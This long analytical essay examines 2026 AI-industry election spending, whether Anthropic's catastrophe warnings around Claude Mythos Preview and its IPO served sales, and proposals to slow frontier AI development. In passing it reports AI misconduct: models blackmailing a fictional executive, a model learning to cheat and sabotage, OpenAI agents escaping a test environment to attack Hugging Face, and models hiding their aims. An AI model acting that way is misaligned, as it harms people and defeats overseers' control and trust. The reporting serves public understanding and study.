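Published totals for the race differ because they cover different committees. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million for the two main networks alone. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarises a report in The Verge, gave $27.41 million: $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. Larsen's committee and Dream NYC account for at least $4 million of the $6 million difference, and the rest is probably late spending that the two counts treated differently. The Information put the total at nearly $30 million. All three totals exclude Bloomberg's money, which had no obvious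 connection to AI, and Nuestro PAC's, which may have had some connection.

Voters heard little about catastrophe from either side. One Think Big advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said, according to Wright's CNN report. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a backer of Leading the Future. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work, and his campaign sent Think Big a letter demanding that it withdraw claims it called "false and defamatory". City & State (2026) reported that the group did not back down and had spent $326,000 on the advertisement.

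A later Think Big commercial said corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. His supporters answered with one in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the super PAC that Trump's big donors had built to destroy Bores (Fortune, 2026). These advertisements were about immigration, Trump and rich donors. Leading the Future did much the same elsewhere. A commercial by American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning artificial intelligence (Texas Tribune, 2026). Professional campaigners on both sides evidently thought other subjects would move more voters than AI risk.

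Lasher beat Bores by 39.1 per cent to 35 per cent, a margin of about 5,000 votes. But Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you". So Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner held much the same views on AI. Carson had said "We win either way" before the vote, according to *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

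Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework for AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode took this as an admission that the group had not caused the result. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had nearly elected him. Calvin supports Bores's law, so he had reason to read the result that way. Bores also received more than twice as much outside support as Leading the Future spent against him, so the backlash cannot fully explain his rise. An article republished by Encode AI cited an anonymous source familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who said the group was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale.

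Citation Needed lists $8.2 million in spending by the whole network against Democrats, the same amount it lists against Bores, and no spending against Republicans.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect help. This explains the spending better than the difference between the two candidates, who supported the same bill. A network that only wanted a vote for AI safety in Congress had little reason to spend $13 million choosing between them.

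### The general election

Some reports say that AI and crypto companies together spent $250 million on the midterms and lost most of the contested races. The total comes from White's tracker, which covers both industries. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Fairshake, the main crypto network, and Leading the Future share a strategist and a structure but have different aims.

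Combining crypto and AI spending makes the AI industry's defeat look much more expensive than it was. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent opposing Democrat Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race.

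White's *Election results* counts 12 races as competitive, meaning forecasters rate them a toss-up or leaning towards one party. AI groups spent money on nine of them, sometimes only in the primary.

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
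| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
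| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC of technology workers and activists who want stricter rules. Both of Leading the Future's candidates in the table lost, while Public First's side won two of its three races. These are too few races to show that voters preferred one policy to the other. Most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Ohio, Maine and Kansas, and Public First's Marques also lost. AI probably hurt Graham somewhat in South Carolina, where her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but the nickname referred to data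 centers rather than AI catastrophe.

The networks avoided most contested seats. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

Safe seats also explain the networks' high win rate in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Every candidate Public First backed had won except Bores. But many of these candidates would have won anyway. Leading the Future spent about $1 million each on Ritchie Torres and Joe Morelle, two New York congressmen whose primaries City & State described as relatively uncompetitive.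 Such spending may earn the goodwill of a future committee member, but the wins are weak evidence of what voters think.

The networks gave different accounts of how they had done. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In July, a spokesman for Leading the Future had said that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The title of White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), goes on to mention that the two industries say they didn't lose. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

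### Two predictions, one payment

Leading the Future's donors paid to stop the rules that catastrophe warnings had inspired, as the claim that warnings harm the industry predicts. They spent more against the RAISE Act's sponsor than against any other candidate, though Hochul had already weakened his law enough that the network could support it. Their spending shows that they expected strict rules to cost them money. It doesn't show how much, if anything, such rules would have cost the industry, since investors can overestimate a threat and have reason to fight even small costs.

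A third of the money disclosed in the lead committee's filings came from Brockman, the president of one of the largest frontier developers, and his wife. The donors were also not the small firms that the claim usually presents as victims. If the leading developers had expected safety laws to protect them as a group, Brockman would have funded Bores's election rather than a committee that opposed him.

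The narrower charge against Anthropic could still be true, because its $40 million is as consistent with an attempt to burden its rivals as with a sincere belief in the danger.

The choice of candidate is slightly more informative. Lasher had supported the same law, so electing Bores instead would have brought Anthropic no obvious commercial gain. Bores had also sponsored the stricter original version, which Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised. People at Anthropic may have helped Bores because they agreed with him, or to show other politicians that regulating AI would win them support.

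Gifts from employees of rival companies are harder to explain by self-interest. By 4 June, Transformer's tracker had listed 56 contributions from Anthropic's employees to Bores's own campaign, worth $186,000. It also listed 30 from Google's employees, worth $73,800, and 21 from OpenAI's, worth $57,500. The OpenAI employees were helping a candidate their company's president was spending money to defeat, and they stood to gain nothing from a law that favoured Anthropic. The sums are small, and some of the donors may just have wanted a former engineer in Congress.

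## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge that danger sells, 2026

AI companies could profit from catastrophe warnings even if no legislature acted on them. According to the marketing claim, they stress danger because it makes their products look powerful. A bank that hears a model can break into its systems may conclude that the model could also write better software than the bank's engineers. In April 2026 Sacks accused Anthropic of timing alarming studies to coincide with product launches, a version of the claim that can be checked against the dates.

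The suspicion that AI companies use warnings of danger to sell their products goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Pritzos points out in *Between Calls #3* that nine months later OpenAI admitted it had found "no strong evidence of misuse". Three of the people involved, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus writes that they have used the same tactic ever since, which he sums up as "scare, hype, release". Marcus supported licensing at the 2023 Senate hearing, so he is not attacking the warnings to fend off regulation. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so the warning did not sell a product, but the company set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

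Academics have made the broader argument that a warning can help the seller whatever the speaker's motive. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected in 2023 that the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause exaggerated what AI systems could do.

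Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticizes Anthropic itself more harshly. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company has marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Her charge concerns Anthropic's reputation for care, whereas Sacks and Marcus are talking about its models' reputation for power. A company can advertise its care without calling its product dangerous, but Anthropic says both that its models could be dangerous and that it is the company to trust with them.

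### The restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, which are Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

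Much of this looks like good salesmanship. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services, most of the other partners are the kind of large customer software companies want, and free credits are a standard way to get customers used to a product. But Google also competes with Anthropic at the frontier, and giving a rival access is an odd way to create scarcity. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by May, companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to such models. One would expect that demand if the warning worked as an advertisement, but also if it was true and they wanted to defend themselves.

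On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Marcus would call this the release stage. A temporary head start for defenders would look roughly the same, and whether one was justified depends on what Mythos Preview could do in April.

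### Was the warning exaggerated?

Security experts disagreed about this from the start. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known, called it a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says the main question is whether older models could already do most of what Mythos Preview did.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model in April. Some of the tests were puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best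 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed both simulations.

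Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to settle the argument. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills and an attacker needs both. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

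Epoch also traced some of the scepticism to flawed comparisons. Several early ones that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview had used an older, weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic's partners received. Others used tests where both models scored close to the maximum, so they could not show how far apart the models were.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the partners had been given up to $100 million of computing to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. AISLE, a security startup, said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. The best counter-example is curl, heavily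 audited data-transfer software in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic was right about exploitation and probably overstated the advance in discovery. That is a fair amount of exaggeration in an announcement that influenced governments, but it falls well short of a stunt. The model's ability to break into a badly defended network supports a warning about cyberattacks. The tests provide no evidence about extinction, however, and Amodei's larger fears need other support.

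### Launches and safety publications

Sacks's version of the claim can be checked by comparing dates. The table lists eight alarming publications by Anthropic or its founders between June 2025 and February 2026, just before Sacks spoke, and the Claude model launch nearest to each.

| Publication | Date | Nearest launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive | 20 June 2025 | Opus 4, 22 May | 29 days after |
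| Report on criminals using Claude for extortion | 27 August 2025 | Opus 4.1, 5 August | 22 days after |
| Clark's essay saying he was "deeply afraid" | 13 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5, 15 October | 2 days before |
| Report on Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude | 13 November 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 November | 11 days before |
| Study of a model that learned to cheat and then to sabotage | 21 November 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 November | 3 days before |
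| Amodei's 20,000-word essay on catastrophic risks | Late January 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 February | About 10 days before |
| Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude | 10 February 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 February | 5 days after |
| Risk report on catastrophic dangers | Late February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, 17 February | About a week after |

Six of the eight publications came within two weeks of a launch, but this is only weak support for Sacks, because Anthropic launches models so often that 146 of the 273 days in this period fell within two weeks of one. If the publication dates had been random, six or more of the eight would have fallen that close about one time in five. The result also depends on which publications count as alarming, and a different choice could easily move it either way.

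Some of the overlap has a routine explanation. The sabotage report of 10 February covered Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had little choice but to publish it around then. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took its headline from tests in which Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The company's safety policy also sets out which safeguards a new model needs, so revisions tend to come just before launches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a version dated 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement.

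Clark's and Amodei's essays are harder to explain this way, because nothing tied them to a particular model. Amodei wrote in his that humanity "needs to wake up", and The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) gave him the kind of coverage an advertiser would pay for. He may have chosen the date with the launch in mind, or he may have published the long essay in January because that was when he finished it.

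### Did it pay?

Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose sharply in 2026. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $965 billion in late May, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, which put it above OpenAI for the first time. Its valuation in February was $380 billion.

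Anthropic's quarterly accounts make it less likely that Mythos helped than those dates suggest. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for the whole of 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $11.555 billion came in the second quarter. That leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter, so Anthropic's revenue in the three months before it announced Mythos Preview was already higher than in all of 2025.

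Revenue grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second. If annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, the last quarter of that year probably brought in no more than $2.25 billion, so revenue had at least doubled in the quarter before Mythos too. There is little sign that growth changed pace. Fable 5 was on sale for only the last three weeks of the second quarter, so nearly all of that quarter's revenue must have come from other models.

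Investors' enthusiasm grew at about the same rate as the sales.

| Date | Value of the company | Annual revenue at about that time | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $18.9 billion (first quarter times four) | 20 |
| Late May 2026 | $965 billion | $46.2 billion (second quarter times four) | 21 |
| 19 November 2026 | $1.3 trillion | At least $65 billion (July rate) | 20 or less |

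If frightening talk had led investors to value the company more highly relative to its sales, the last column should have risen after April, but it hardly moved. The comparison is rough because investors pay for expected sales as well as current ones.

Customers' behaviour suggests that something other than the warnings raised Anthropic's sales. Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to Huxiu's summary. They had used the models for months and knew what they could do, so a press release about hacking is unlikely to have persuaded them to spend more. Anthropic was also warning of catastrophe in 2023, when its founders signed the extinction statement, but its revenue that year was $41 million.

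Heavy business use of Anthropic's products is a simpler explanation for its rise in revenue, which critics sometimes treat as proof that the warnings sold products. The warnings may still have increased sales, but testing that would require a comparison with a company that had the same models and gave no warnings. Mowshowitz noted that growth slowed in the third quarter, the first full quarter in which Fable 5 was on sale.

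### What caution cost

Anthropic kept a model it considered its best off the general market for nine weeks. If selling it to everyone would have raised revenue by a tenth over that time, the delay cost about $800 million, based on second-quarter sales. The tenth is a guess, and the real loss may have been much smaller, because customers would have bought less of the older models and because Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it needed. A company short of computing power has a commercial reason to ration an expensive model. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. Fable 5.1, released in September, costs $10 and $50, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

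The $100 million of free credits probably cost Anthropic about half that, since computing took up 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year.

The Commerce Department imposed a larger cost in June, when it temporarily limited foreign access to Fable 5. A week after the model's launch, Roytburg (2026) told investors in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government could shut the company down. Officials had other reasons to be hostile to Anthropic, but the company had spent two months telling them how dangerous such models were, which can only have made the decision easier to defend. The company's total sales at the July rate were about $180 million a day, so each day of the restriction could have cost it at most that much.

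EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it had delayed training a new model to protect it better against theft. A delay of that length matters when companies are racing to develop AI, but it is weaker evidence of public spirit than it seems, since the safeguards protected Anthropic's most valuable property.

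The dispute with the Pentagon does not belong on this list. It began because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and neither refusal depended on a warning of catastrophe.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft filing for its share offering on 1 June, eight days before it released Fable 5, and filed the public version on 26 October. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The first trades valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), but by the close its value had fallen to $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes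 first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The shares still ended the day 17 per cent above the offer price, while American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

A prospectus must describe the risks to an investment. Before the filing, the website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss because it set the company apart from its competitors. It said a document signed by Anthropic's officers and directors would be a harder test.

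| Subject | What Anthropic's people told the public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent; Hubinger put it above 10 per cent within the decade | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or give it great autonomy |
| Control | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The company's ability to measure how well its models behave "may decline" as they get better at hiding their aims |
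| AI that improves AI | Amodei's June policy essay named it among the dangers that could justify blocking a model | The company must achieve it or lose to rivals, though progress could outrun its safeguards |
| Regulation | Congress should require tests of the most powerful models | Tighter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated places |

The investors' column draws on several readings of the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) covers the passages on extinction and on measuring behaviour, along with Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the disclosure that four Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, although the company found no sign that they were pursuing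 aims of their own.

These reporters found the warnings extreme, but they had chosen the most startling sentences from a very long list of risks. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had understated the danger, and he noticed that it described extinction in the passive voice, as something that might happen without anyone causing it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about risks to people other than investors, but that is mostly a fault of prospectuses in general.

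The biggest difference concerns AI that improves AI. Amodei told the public in June that governments should be able to stop a model on these grounds, and in October his company told investors that its future depended on building such a model. The statements don't contradict each other, since a company may want governments to regulate a race that it needs to win. But an investor who read only the prospectus would get a rather different idea of Anthropic's attitude toward such AI.

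The filing is a poorer test of sincerity than The State of AI supposed. Investors sue companies for hiding bad news but rarely for overstating it, so Anthropic faces much more legal risk from omitting a danger than from exaggerating one. Once Amodei had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, the lawyers more or less had to include the subject.

Anthropic's account of regulation fits poorly with the entrenchment claim. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company told investors a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) points to a passage about competitors in less regulated regions, which states the hampering claim nearly as Sacks would put it. However, companies list only dangers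 in the risk section, so it would not be expected to mention how regulation might keep rivals out.

Even if warnings of danger help sales, Anthropic also told investors that its "public positions on AI regulation and safety" could bring political backlash and unequal enforcement, and that it would continue to take them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company named the return of the export controls as a risk.

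### Other companies' filings

Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus. Ortutay counted 93 pages out of 335 for Anthropic and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also competes in AI. Length is a crude measure, because much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as staff, competition and about $750 billion in computing commitments, and a company can warn of catastrophe in one line.

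The wording matters more, and Mills wrote that no company in modern times had gone to such existential extremes in a share offering. Microsoft's annual reports have for years warned shareholders of familiar commercial risks, such as lawsuits and brand damage from flawed or biased AI, even though two of its executives were among the first to sign the extinction statement. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June without Anthropic's reputation for alarm, so investors evidently do not need to be frightened before they will buy, though SpaceX also had rocket and satellite businesses to offer them.

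OpenAI would make a fairer comparison, because it builds similar models and its chief executive has given similar warnings. It has confidentially filed its own draft, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the offering next year.

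## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Most of the rules that warnings had inspired by mid-2026 required companies to test their models, publish plans and report accidents. In July, employees of the leading companies asked for the means to slow AI development, which could cost the companies far more. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published ideas for how to do so. A slowdown would hold the industry back on purpose, so the claim of harm to industry is true of it almost by definition. Whether it would also entrench the leaders depends on the design, because slowing everyone down could either preserve or destroy the leader's advantage.

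### From a staff letter to Amodei's essay

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They asked Washington to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" AI development once AI itself does much of it, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as a precaution in case slowing down ever became necessary. The signatories' reason was that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much faster progress would then become.

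*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. People seldom sign anonymously when they are repeating their employer's publicity, though the employers were not hostile to the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

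Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained why no company had slowed down on its own. A company that slows alone loses customers to the others, and one that keeps going while the others slow can take the market. Each therefore does best by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

That summer a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Pachocki then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his warning less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model.

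On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective and attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and more ability could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

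Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same continuing access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and said that outsiders could not verify any promise to slow down without them.

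Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the essay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI developing its own successors), and a general pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for much more than was in the draft bill his company had been circulating in Congress the month before.

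### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a two-page agreement at the White House with six executives: Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

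*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other people's systems. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor should check it again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

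None of this limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so opponents and supporters of a slowdown could sign the same document, much as people who favoured opposite policies had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Huang and Zuckerberg gave up nothing they had been defending. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

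The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and some of the companies were already taking them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and an end to the race. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways.

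The accord cannot currently shut anyone out, because startups that did not sign it have no obligations under it. If Congress made it law for every developer, the auditor and the board committee would become fixed costs, and the same calculation would apply as for California's thresholds.

### OpenAI's ceiling and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's proposal came two months later, on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

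Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word fragment that could come next, and the score depends on how much probability it gave to the one that did. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, while 2 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model.

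OpenAI has tracked the figure since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has measured it on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in loss can mean large differences in ability.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported Altman and Brockman's 30 November proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. Under Pachocki's version, labs would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive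 cost". Neither their essay nor Pachocki's named an outside body to check the scores.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's own loss figures and two objections. First, the labs' scores can't be compared because each lab tests its models on its own code. Second, a cap on loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results, which he thought "may be a more dangerous path". He pointed to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives these figures and notes that Kaplan, unlike OpenAI, mentioned outside evaluators.

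The first objection is more serious than it looks, because a high loss would leave a lab more room to grow under a ceiling, and the lab could get one by testing its models on unusually messy code. The labs could agree on a common test, but it would have to consist of text that none of them had trained on, and someone would have to enforce that.

A cap on pretraining would also help whichever company is better at reinforcement learning. The scores are not comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is OpenAI or Anthropic, and they can infer little about either company's motives from the exchange. Kaplan's second objection doesn't depend on his motives, because o1 improved on GPT-4o with hardly any change in loss.

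### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

Companies that agree to hold back face a legal problem however they define the limit. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any harm. They are more lenient towards joint technical standards, weighing the benefits against the damage to competition. A shared test for dangerous abilities looks like a standard, but a promise not to release better models until next year looks much more like a limit on output, since customers would get less than competition would have given them.

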